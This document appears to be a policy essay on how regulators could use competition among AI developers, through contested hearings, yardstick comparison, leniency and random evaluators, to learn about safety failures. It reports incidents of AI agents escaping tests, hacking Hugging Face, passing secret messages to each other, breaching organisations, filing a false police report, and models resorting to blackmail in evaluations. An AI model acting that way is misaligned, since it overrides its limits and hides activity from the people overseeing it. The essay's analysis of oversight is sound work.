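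Hugging Face later supplied much of the detail. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face published a full reconstruction on 27 July and corrected part of it three days later. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* that OpenAI staff first discussed the attack publicly at a security conference on 5 August and traced its origins to 7 May. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings before the attack.

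Anthropic also had problems with its models. On 30 July it disclosed that they had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In October it revealed that one of its models had sent Philadelphia police a false murder report in July. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) mentions this case and a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents had tried to fill in visa forms on the State Department's website.

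OpenAI disclosed in late September that its models had unexpectedly interacted with government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. It said the models had accessed only public information (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

| Incident | When it happened | When it became public | Who disclosed it |
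|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role later that month | The victim, then the company |
| OpenAI agents secretly passed messages to each other | From May | 5 August | The company |
| Anthropic models breached three organisations | From April | 30 July | The company |
| An Anthropic model sent police a false murder report | July | October | The company |
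| OpenAI models interacted with US government websites | Summer | Late September | The company |
| Anthropic agents tried to fill in visa forms | Unclear | Probably October | The press reported it; the original source is unclear |

No competitor is known to have exposed any of these incidents. A victim made the quickest disclosure, within five days of the start of the attack. The companies usually took weeks or months, but that doesn't prove they hid anything, because they may have discovered the problem late. According to Ars Technica, as cited by Infobae, both companies had delayed reporting some incidents.

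The record is short and would not include a private tip from a developer to an official. It also includes only incidents that somebody noticed and made public. A victim can't report an intrusion it never detects, and a company may keep quiet about a failure that harmed nobody outside it.

### What a competitor could have known

Anthropic couldn't see into OpenAI's test environment, so it probably had no way of knowing about the agents' messages in May. But if Anthropic knew by then about its own breaches in April, it could have warned officials that agents sometimes escaped from tests of this kind. The warning would have been useful even if it named no other company, but it would have drawn attention to Anthropic's own failures.

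Competitors with similar problems have reason not to criticize each other. A developer that accuses another of losing control of its agents can expect questions about its own, and in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic would have found those questions awkward to answer. Amodei did cite a rival's failure, the Hugging Face attack, to support an argument in his September essay, but the attack had been public for two months by then and he revealed nothing new about it.

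The companies may also know more about each other than they say in public. The joint safety work that OpenAI revealed in September could help one company address a danger that another has found. It could also leave officials uninformed if the companies routinely share their failures only with each other.

Developers sometimes volunteer criticism of the whole field. On 13 November Anthropic published a paper arguing that tests using a single question may not show how a model behaves as a conversation develops. Kumari describes the paper in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* and adds that much testing still takes place inside the companies. A regulator could use Anthropic's argument to question any developer's test results, including Anthropic's, but couldn't learn from it which company has had a dangerous failure.

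### When two rivals tested each other

Competitors can find out more when they have access to a rival's models. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Each used an API, a connection that lets outside software send requests to a model, and relaxed some of its own external filters that would have blocked the other's tests.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise, which compared four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. An automated auditor based on Claude invented difficult situations and held conversations with each model, about 1,000 of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. Another copy of Claude scored the results, usually without knowing which model it was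 judging.

Some findings reflected badly on OpenAI. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help to simulated users who wanted to do serious harm, and in most cases a simple request was enough. In one fictional scenario, o3 used blackmail in 9 per cent of runs and o4-mini in 1 per cent. But Anthropic's researchers found that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall. A company has little commercial reason to praise a competitor's safety, so this finding is more believable than the criticism would be alone.

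OpenAI (2025) tested the two Claude models in four areas:

- **Conflicting instructions.** The Claude models were generally strong, and slightly better than o3 at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them.
- **Jailbreaks.** These are tricks for getting a model past its trained-in limits, and the Claude models resisted them less well than o3 and o4-mini.
- **False answers.** The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70 per cent of the questions in some tests. OpenAI's models declined less often but made more things up.
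- **Scheming.** In tests of whether a model would deceive people or pursue hidden aims, o3 and Sonnet 4 did best.

A regulator could have learned a lot from these reports, but not enough to rank the companies. Anthropic had built its tools for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors using them in about 6 per cent of all transcripts. Neither company aimed for an exact comparison. Anthropic's researchers also left out tests that depend on a model's private reasoning, which they couldn't see.

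Each company showed its results to the other before publishing its own report. Anthropic said this would reduce the chance of serious misunderstandings. Sharing results also let each company object before publication. Both reports appeared on 27 August 2025, after OpenAI had released GPT-5. People had been using GPT-4.1 for months before the public learned how it responded to dangerous requests.

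No second round of tests is known. Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher quoted by iAfrica, hoped such tests would become a "regular practice", but Bowman and colleagues expected them to remain a small part of Anthropic's evaluations because they take so much organising. Tension between the companies didn't help. According to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access soon after the tests, in a dispute over its terms of use.

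In September 2026 The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies were close to a new agreement. Its main terms, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models*, are that it would be legally binding, cover models already on sale, and forbid each company to keep the other's data. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, cautions that nobody had presented the deal as complete.

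Such tests would probably have missed much of what happened in July. Holland & Knight estimates that about 95 per cent of the agents that escaped were running an internal research model, which a competitor with access only to commercial models could not have tested. The ban on keeping data would also leave a company without the transcripts to prove to a regulator later that a rival's model had failed.

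### Evaluators, contractors and former employees

Outside evaluators can sometimes notice problems that competitors can't. METR, an independent research group, has analysed incidents for both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is better placed than either company to notice a problem they share. After the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research produced a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the agents were looking for answers to pass a test. But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored.

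OpenAI had asked for this analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the two groups to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. They could therefore say a lot about how the attack happened, but the warnings OpenAI had missed in May and June fell outside that period. The public had to rely on OpenAI's own report for those.

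Evaluators may also lack the freedom to publish what they find. Amodei wanted evaluators inside each company to report incidents as they happened, and said in September that they should publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI made a similar promise. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the negotiations as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications as of 5 October.

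Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish, but it kept a right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major cuts. Reuters also saw a contract that could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. To judge a danger, a regulator may need the same information that a company considers a trade secret.

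Rivalry was one reason for the restrictions, because the companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to a competitor. One proposal would have barred anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would protect a company's plans, but it would also prevent any one evaluator from seeing that two developers had made the same mistake, or that one had solved a problem the other called unavoidable. In this case, competition could leave a regulator less well informed than if the companies had nothing to hide from each other.

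Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had much reason to reveal these negotiations, since both wanted some control. Reuters learned about them from people who spoke anonymously.

Former employees can speak more openly, but they don't always describe specific incidents. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* quotes a former Anthropic researcher's warning that AI could become "smart enough to kill us". An official might take that seriously as an expert's judgement, but would still need to ask which tests or events led to it. A person who moves to a competing developer may know the answer but may also have signed an agreement not to disclose it.

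### What businesses tell agencies in writing

Companies also inform American agencies by commenting on proposed rules and requests for information. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,664 comments on 40 AI-related dockets, the files agencies open for these consultations. It leaves out mass campaigns and comments shorter than two pages, uses a language model to find citations, and classifies commenters by type.

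In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, civil society groups 2.3 times as many, governments 2.2 times and trade groups 1.7 times. In a comment of typical length, businesses cited about four sources on average and universities nearly ten. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mostly on websites.

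This is evidence against information capture by overload, at least in written comments, but it doesn't show that businesses have little influence or know less. Tran and colleagues point out that industry has great advantages in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress. A company can also send an agency a short comment and explain the difficult parts at a private meeting.

Citations are also a poor measure of the evidence a regulator most needs from a developer, because a developer can describe its own experiments, whereas a university has to cite someone else's. Alder's contract, for instance, would have added to its citation count only if Alder had cited it as a source. The researchers also excluded extra attachments and spreadsheets, where a company might put its test records. They had good reasons, since most of the extra attachments they reviewed were duplicates or background material,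 but as a result the study doesn't show how often businesses provide original data.

The researchers compared types of commenter, not rival developers. The 709 business comments come from many kinds of company, so the averages can't show whether Anthropic ever corrected OpenAI, or whether two developers left out the same inconvenient fact. The researchers also didn't measure what regulators did with the evidence. Testing whether rivalry informs an agency would require comparing what competing developers said about the same facts, in public and in private, and then checking who was right.

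### What the FTC can demand

A regulator that can demand documents doesn't have to rely on rivals for information. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which investigates unfair and deceptive business practices, opened an inquiry into AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September. Capelouto and Gold (2026) report in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the inquiry also covers METR, so the agency may be able to question an evaluator as well as the companies that hired it.

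On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas, legal orders to hand over information, of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026) first reported them in *Scoop*. According to Infobae, the agency wanted documents on safety incidents and protective measures, along with marketing material and privacy policies. Officials can use these to compare what a company told its customers about safety with what its staff knew. Competitors can't make that comparison because they can read the advertisements but not the internal messages.

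On 26 October the FTC went further and demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. People at other AI companies received similar demands. Documents may show that someone received a warning, but testimony can help establish whether that person understood it and why no one acted on it.

The agency can also order companies to answer written questions about how they operate, under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. National Law Review's *Federal Trade Commission Issues New 6(b) Orders*, which concerns personalised prices, explains that a company may ask to limit or cancel such an order, and that the FTC can sue one that refuses to comply. The FTC used this power in 2024 to ask Anthropic, OpenAI and three larger companies about their partnerships. In 2025 it ordered seven chatbot companies to explain, among other things, how they reduced harm to children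 (FTC, 2025).

Compulsory powers matter most when people disagree about what happened. News reports generally described the agents as going beyond their instructions, but Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, told Reuters that reviews of the logs showed the agents following instructions rather than acting on their own. If he is right, the companies may need to give better instructions, which may not be enough if he is wrong. The original logs could help settle the question, but no competitor has them.

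But the FTC is a consumer protection agency, so its questions may not cover everything an AGI regulator would need to know. An internal model can be dangerous before any consumer uses it. Officials also have to know what to ask for, and a rival's engineers might be able to tell them which records a careful developer would keep. Ferguson's other role could also affect the inquiry. He co-chairs a White House task force that, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, seems more interested in American leadership in AI than in regulating it.

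That task force has ordered all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately, according to Infobae. Such an order could shorten the delays in the table, but a company can report only what it has noticed. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the Hugging Face attack until 20 July, four days after the victim announced it. Officials could have learned of the danger earlier only if companies had also been required to report lesser warning signs, such as the agents' unexpected messages in May, and if OpenAI's staff had recognised those signs as worth reporting.

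## How a regulator could use the rivalry

Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models voluntarily in 2025, and the arrangement lasted only as long as both wanted it. An AGI regulator could require developers to answer each other's evidence, and fine those that keep quiet about a danger they share. It would also need methods that don't depend on rivalry, because developers sometimes all want to hide the same fact. Regulators of electricity, water and banking have used several of these methods for decades. Among them, outside evaluation is the most advanced in AI, but developers mostly set the terms.

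### Contested hearings

Suppose Birch, the developer that wants fewer tests, tells the regulator that a test costs $15 million. In a contested hearing, the regulator would send Birch's evidence to Alder and the other developers, which could file replies and question Birch's witnesses. Birch would have to answer on the record, and the regulator would normally treat any point Birch ignored as conceded. Officials would also publish a note of every private meeting with a developer, so that Alder could respond to what Birch said.

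The hearing would show how Birch calculated its figure. Birch may have counted the wages of engineers it would employ anyway, while Alder, which claims $2 million, may have left out computing power. The regulator can learn little from the two totals until both companies list what they included. A rival's engineers are probably the best people to spot a missing item, if their employer gains from pointing it out.

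Many American states set electricity prices through hearings like this, and the Federal Communications Commission makes lobbyists file a summary of most meetings about its pending rules. Formal hearings can be very slow. The Food and Drug Administration took about a decade to settle its rules for peanut butter, including whether it had to be 87 or 90 per cent peanuts. An AI regulator would need short deadlines, because the models under review would be obsolete long before such a hearing ended.

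Developers could defeat the purpose of a hearing by reaching a deal before it starts. American agencies sometimes encourage deals through negotiated rulemaking, in which the interested parties draft a rule together. *Enlightened Regulatory Capture* calls the results mixed. *Tripartism* (1991), an article by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, notes that the Environmental Protection Agency's negotiations were praised as an improvement on fighting over rules in court but criticized for excluding outsiders. Negotiation is a reasonable way to find a rule that all the parties accept, but it works poorly for finding out what a test costs. The regulator could let Alder and Birch settle only after both had filed their evidence.

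### Yardstick comparison

A regulator can also use rivals' figures even if the rivals aren't arguing with each other. In *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, Shleifer (1985) proposed basing a regulated monopoly's price on the costs of identical firms instead of its own. A firm then keeps what it saves by cutting its costs and gains nothing by exaggerating them.

An AGI regulator wouldn't set prices, but it could judge claims about test costs in the same way. Suppose it wants each developer to spend about $12 million a year on outside tests. It divides $12 million by a benchmark cost per test to get the number of tests. Four developers each say what a test costs them, and the regulator sets each developer's benchmark from the other three claims.

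| Developer | Claimed cost | Mean of the other three | Median of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $2 million | $7.3 million | $4 million |
| Dogwood | $3 million | $7 million | $4 million |
| Cedar | $4 million | $6.7 million | $3 million |
| Birch | $15 million | $3 million | $3 million |

If the regulator accepted Birch's claim, Birch would have to test only once every 15 months. With a benchmark of $3 million, it would have to test four times a year. But Birch's claim also raises Alder's benchmark to $7.3 million, so Alder would have to test fewer than twice a year. The median is much less sensitive to one extreme claim, and would give Alder a benchmark of $4 million and three tests a year.

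The median stops working if a second developer exaggerates. If Cedar also claims $15 million, the median for Alder and Dogwood rises to $15 million. If all four claim $15 million, every mean and median is $15 million, and each developer tests once every 15 months. The regulator can't tell from the claims alone that they are exaggerated.

Suppose a test really costs each of the four developers $3 million. Each saves $9.6 million a year by spending $2.4 million instead of $12 million. A developer that told the truth would keep its easy benchmark for a year, because that benchmark doesn't depend on its own claim. But if the others then responded with honest claims, it would lose $9.6 million in every later year. With a discount factor of 0.9, that loss is worth $86.4 million today, so the developer would need a reward larger than that to tell the truth.

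*Yardstick competition, franchise bidding and collusive incentives* (Chong and Huet, 2006) models two identical firms in this position and finds that collusion is harder to sustain when the regulator rewards the firm that tells the truth. The reward could be a quick decision on a developer's next model, which might well be worth more than $86.4 million. But offering quicker decisions would give developers a new favour to lobby for.

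The choice of benchmark also affects how easily firms can collude. Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder (2015), in *Design of Yardstick Competition and Consumer Prices*, argue that collusion is easiest when the regulator holds every firm to the lowest claim. In their model, a firm that cuts its costs below the agreed level then also lowers the price it receives, so it gains nothing by breaking the agreement, even in the first year. When each firm's benchmark is the average of the others, breaking the agreement is profitable at first, and collusion lasts only if firms value next year's dollar at more than 50 cents.

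They also ran a laboratory experiment in which people chose their costs knowing how the regulator would set prices. The lowest-cost benchmark led to the highest consumer prices. A benchmark based on the average of the other firms led to lower prices than one based on a weighted average of the whole industry, but with a somewhat higher risk of collusion.

Dijkstra and colleagues list real examples in British water and electricity, Dutch and Spanish energy grids, Japanese railways and Norwegian buses. In several cases firms became more efficient or prices fell, and in others the results were less good. Shleifer also says Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, uses a very similar scheme when it pays hospitals according to the patient's diagnosis.

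The firms must be comparable, or differ in ways the regulator can see. Birch's tests might really cost $15 million because it sells five times as many models as Alder, which the regulator could check before adjusting the benchmark. But if Birch says its models are harder to test, the regulator again has to rely on Birch's word.

### Leniency for the first to report

Suppose Alder discovers that its agents can escape from a common kind of test environment, and suspects that Birch has the same problem. The law requires developers to report such hazards, and the fine for concealing one is $100 million. The regulator has a 10 per cent chance of discovering a concealed hazard on its own. It reduces the fine to $20 million for the first developer that reports the hazard.

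If Alder is sure that Birch will say nothing, staying silent costs Alder an average of $10 million and reporting costs $20 million, so silence is cheaper. Now suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that Birch will report, independent of whether the regulator finds out for itself. If Alder stays silent, it avoids the fine only if the regulator does not find out and Birch does not report. The chance of that is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63 per cent, so Alder's expected fine is $37 million and reporting is cheaper. Alder should report whenever it thinks the chance that Birch will do so is higher than one in nine.

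These sums assume that Alder reports before Birch. If Birch reported first in half of the cases where both reported, Alder's expected fine for reporting would be $32 million, still less than its expected fine for staying silent. If Birch reported first in all of those cases, Alder's expected fine for reporting would be $44 million, and it would stay silent.

Competition authorities in the United States and Europe have long broken up price-fixing cartels by offering leniency to the first company that reports. No AI regulator is known to have tried this for safety hazards. The fine must be large enough that companies want to avoid it, and SB 53's limit of $1 million is unlikely to make developers compete to report first.

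Trust among the developers would defeat the scheme. If Alder and Birch each expect the other to stay silent, both will. Private safety talks could make such trust easier to build. The regulator could cut the reduced fine to $5 million, which would make reporting better for Alder than silence even if it trusts Birch completely, but developers would then have less reason to prevent the hazard. It could instead use inspectors and whistleblowers to raise its own chance of discovering the hazard. If that chance is above 20 per cent, a developer would expect to pay less by reporting even when every rival stays silent, so leniency can work despite trust among the developers.

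A developer might also submit a vague warning just to be first. It should get the reduction only if its warning has enough detail for the regulator to reproduce the failure.

### Tests by rivals and by strangers

The regulator could order each developer to let a competitor's engineers test its strongest models, including unreleased ones. Those engineers would know where to look for problems, and their employer would gain if they found any. The only known trial, a voluntary exercise in 2025, was limited to public models.

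Two developers that test each other can agree to go easy on each other. The regulator can make that harder by assigning each developer to test a rival other than the one testing it. A tester might instead exaggerate its rival's failures, so it should have to record every test in a way that lets officials repeat it. The greater difficulty is that engineers who examine a rival's unreleased model will learn things their own company can use.

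Independent evaluators avoid most of that difficulty, but a developer that chooses its own will be tempted to choose a lenient one. Suppose there are five evaluators. Four of them miss a dangerous flaw 20 per cent of the time, and the fifth misses it 80 per cent of the time. A developer that wants a clean report will hire the fifth. If the regulator draws an evaluator at random instead, the chance of missing the flaw falls to 32 per cent. If it draws two, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that both miss it is about 9 per cent. Random assignment also means that evaluators can no longer win customers by being lenient.

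Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) calls this problem "evaluator shopping". It suggests that agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning and assign highly rated ones at random, particularly when the stakes are high. A shared industry fund could pay the evaluators, who might have to wait before taking a job with a developer they had examined. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that Utah lawmakers are considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors.

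Random assignment has worked elsewhere. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues ran an experiment in which auditors were instead assigned at random and paid from a central pool, and their work was sometimes rechecked. The auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less. But because these changes were made together, the experiment doesn't show how much random assignment achieved alone.

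A draw also needs a reasonable number of qualified evaluators, and AI has few. Developers could keep the pool small, or fill it with friendly firms, by lobbying over who qualifies. Pielemeier and colleagues report that Google would prefer established audit firms. There are more of these firms, but they may know little about AI, and many have other business with the developers.

### Evaluators inside the companies

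An evaluator embedded in an AI company can see how it makes a model, as well as the finished model that an occasional visitor sees. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the officials whom American bank regulators station inside large banks. Holland & Knight points out that embedding evaluators doesn't require competitors to coordinate, so it avoids the antitrust problem with agreeing to slow down.

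Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question those redactions in public without revealing what they cover.

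Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need its approval to publish. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access Altman had promised.

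Unlike bank supervisors, these evaluators are there at the company's invitation, and it can presumably ask them to leave. Some also have other reasons to please it. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter from a group of evaluators opposing significant commercial ties of this kind. If the law let a regulator appoint embedded evaluators, a developer could no longer end the arrangement after a bad report.

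Skilled insiders can find flaws a company has missed in its own systems. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

An evaluator that works with several developers can also compare them. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and reviewed non-public evidence. This is a kind of yardstick comparison, based on danger instead of cost. But METR first gave each company a private report, and the company could approve which of that evidence appeared in the public version. If all four companies disliked the same finding, each could have withheld its non-public evidence for it.

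### Protecting trade secrets

Each of these methods discloses information that a competitor would want. Courts that hear disputes between competitors often let only outside lawyers and experts read the most sensitive documents, on condition that they don't share the contents with their clients. A regulator could use the same rule in its hearings. Alder's outside lawyers could then challenge Birch's accounts without Alder's engineers seeing them.

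Anthropic proposes that developers may remove trade secrets and dangerous details from public documents but must say what kind of information they removed. An evaluator who has read the full version would publish an opinion on whether the cuts were appropriate and how much they mattered.

A developer can abuse any rule that protects trade secrets by calling an embarrassing failure a trade secret. The regulator should therefore see everything and have the final say on redactions, and it could fine developers for baseless claims of secrecy. Some cases will still be hard, because a genuine trade secret can also be evidence of a danger.

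### What all the developers want hidden

If all four developers claim that a test costs $15 million, the regulator could pay for one itself. A single test at $3 million would show that all four had exaggerated. The regulator would need staff who could tell a thorough test from a superficial one, but perhaps not staff who could build a frontier model. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators are better placed to judge whether a company's practices are adequate than to write detailed rules for it. Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can hire capable testers. Developers could weaken such a body by hiring away its best people or lobbying against its budget.

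The regulator can also make developers disclose what none of them would volunteer. Anthropic's framework would require them to publish a risk report at least every six months, covering internal models that are substantially riskier than those on sale, and to report any critical safety incident within 15 days. The definition of a critical incident includes model theft and loss of control that injures or kills someone, but it is narrow. The attack on Hugging Face might not have counted, and agents passing secret messages in May probably wouldn't have either. Developers that share an interest in secrecy can get most of what they want by agreeing on a narrow definition, so the regulator should be able to widen it without a new law.

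Disclosure also needs penalties that the regulator would actually use. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) recommends a pyramid of sanctions that rises from persuasion through harsher penalties to revoking a company's licence. If an agency's only penalty is banning a model, a developer knows it won't impose the ban over a late report. In a study of 96 Australian agencies, some with enormous powers hardly ever used them. Firms may have cooperated because of the threat, but the data couldn't show how well those agencies achieved their goals.

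Employees can reveal a secret even when every employer wants to keep it. Suppose 50 people at Birch know that its agents have escaped, and each has a 2 per cent chance of telling the regulator. If they decide independently, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will tell. If Birch tells only five people, the chance falls to about 10 per cent, but it will struggle to fix a problem that so few of its staff know about. The law should protect people who report to the regulator and cancel any contract that forbids them to do so. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI support compulsory protection for whistleblowers across the industry.

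Ayres and Braithwaite's other remedy is tripartism, which adds a public-interest group to the regulator's dealings with a firm. The group receives all the information the regulator has, takes part in the negotiations, and can sue or prosecute under the same law, even if officials overlook a violation. Ayres and Braithwaite accept groups with mixed motives, and suggest that car rental firms might be suitable guardians of car quality, and flour millers of the price of wheat. For AI, an insurer that pays for damage from cyberattacks might do as well as a charity.

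Companies can capture a public-interest group too. Ayres and Braithwaite would guard against this by letting other groups compete for its place, and by giving all its members the information they need to judge their representative. *Tripartism* also mentions giving citizens vouchers to direct public money to the groups they prefer. Even the possibility that a group will step in may have some effect. In the early 1980s Australia's federation of consumer organisations had the resources to sit on only about 50 standards committees at a time. It sometimes declined a seat "for the time being" but asked for the drafts and minutes, so the committee knew it might still turn up.

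*Self-interest and responsive regulation* criticises Ayres and Braithwaite for underestimating the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence. Ayres and Braithwaite call their own case "purely theoretical", although many American states have come close to it by funding consumer advocates who challenge electricity companies. Full access is a particular problem in AI, because a test record might contain instructions for making a weapon. The regulator would have to limit such records to a few vetted representatives of the group. The other members could not then check whether their representatives had used the information well, which makes capture easier.

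### The friendliest firm

All these methods work better when developers cooperate, and some will cooperate more than others. Suppose Alder answers questions within an hour and lends the regulator its engineers. After a year or two, officials may be using Alder's definition of a good test and treating every objection from Birch as an excuse. The rules would then drift towards whatever suits Alder, even if Alder never intended it.

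Anthropic is probably the most likely candidate for this role. It has produced the most detailed proposals and was quick to give outsiders deep access. Both are useful, and a regulator should accept them, but it should not let Anthropic's framework become the standard for everyone just because nobody else had written one.

The Australian study suggests how this could happen. Agencies were less likely to prosecute when they oversaw few companies in a single industry, when the same inspectors kept meeting the same firms, and when many inspectors had worked in that industry. An AGI regulator would probably work under all of these conditions. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that the same conditions help officials and firms cooperate productively and also help firms capture officials, so a low number of prosecutions doesn't show which has happened.

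The usual remedy is to move inspectors between firms regularly. This loses some useful knowledge, since a new inspector may need months to understand how a developer trains its models. Having the old and new inspectors overlap would preserve some of it. The regulator could also ask the least friendly developer to comment first on anything the friendliest one suggests, and publish how often the regulator's decisions rely on evidence from each company. If most of the evidence came from Alder, that would be a good reason to check Alder's claims again, though it wouldn't prove capture.

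### How often to test

Suppose the regulator has to decide how many outside tests each developer must have in a year. A test costs c. Now and then an update gives a model a dangerous ability that the developer's own checks miss, which happens λ times a year on average. Each month that such a model stays in use causes expected harm of H. With n evenly spaced tests a year, a danger goes unnoticed for half the interval between tests on average, or 6/n months. The total yearly cost for each developer, including the harm to the public, is

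nc + 6λH/n,

which is lowest when n = √(6λH/c).

The regulator begins with H at $20 million. Birch says a test costs $15 million, and all the developers say their own checks miss something dangerous only once in ten years. The best number of tests is then 0.9 a year, so Birch gets the yearly test it wanted.

| After this step | Cost of a test | Missed dangers a year | Best number of tests a year |
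|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' first claims | $15 million | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Contested hearing and yardstick comparison | $3 million | 0.1 | 2 |
| Leniency | $3 million | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| Random evaluators, disclosure and whistleblowers | $3 million | 0.4 | 4 |

At the hearing, Alder forces Birch to list what it has counted, and the regulator sets a common definition of a test. The yardstick comparison then gives a cost of about $3 million. But nobody disputes the figure of one missed danger in ten years, because Alder's checks miss things too.

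Dogwood then admits that its checks missed an agent's ability to escape, because it fears that Cedar will report first. Similar admissions follow, and the estimate of missed dangers doubles. The regulator now wants about three tests a year, close to the 120-day interval the Massachusetts Senate approved. Evaluators chosen at random find more failures in the companies' records, a whistleblower points them to others, and the estimate doubles again. At four missed dangers in ten years, yearly tests would cost $51 million a year per developer, nearly all of it in harm to the public, while quarterly tests would cost $24 million.

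The public-interest group then asks where the $20 million came from. If it covers only damage that a court would make the developer pay for, the true figure could be $40 million, and the best number of tests would be between five and six. More evidence might narrow the range between $20 million and $40 million, but the regulator would still have to judge how much risk the public should bear. It should publish the figure it uses and explain why it chose it.

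Developers will also adapt to whatever the regulator decides. If Birch knows its test dates, it can release its riskiest update the day after a test, and a danger could then go unnoticed for the whole interval between tests instead of half of it on average. The regulator could choose the dates at random and require an extra test after any substantial change.

Later evidence could support Birch's request for fewer tests. If two years of quarterly tests on all four developers found only one danger that their own checks had missed, the estimate would fall to about one missed danger per developer every eight years. Two tests a year would then be enough, and the regulator should make that cut even though Birch had asked for it.
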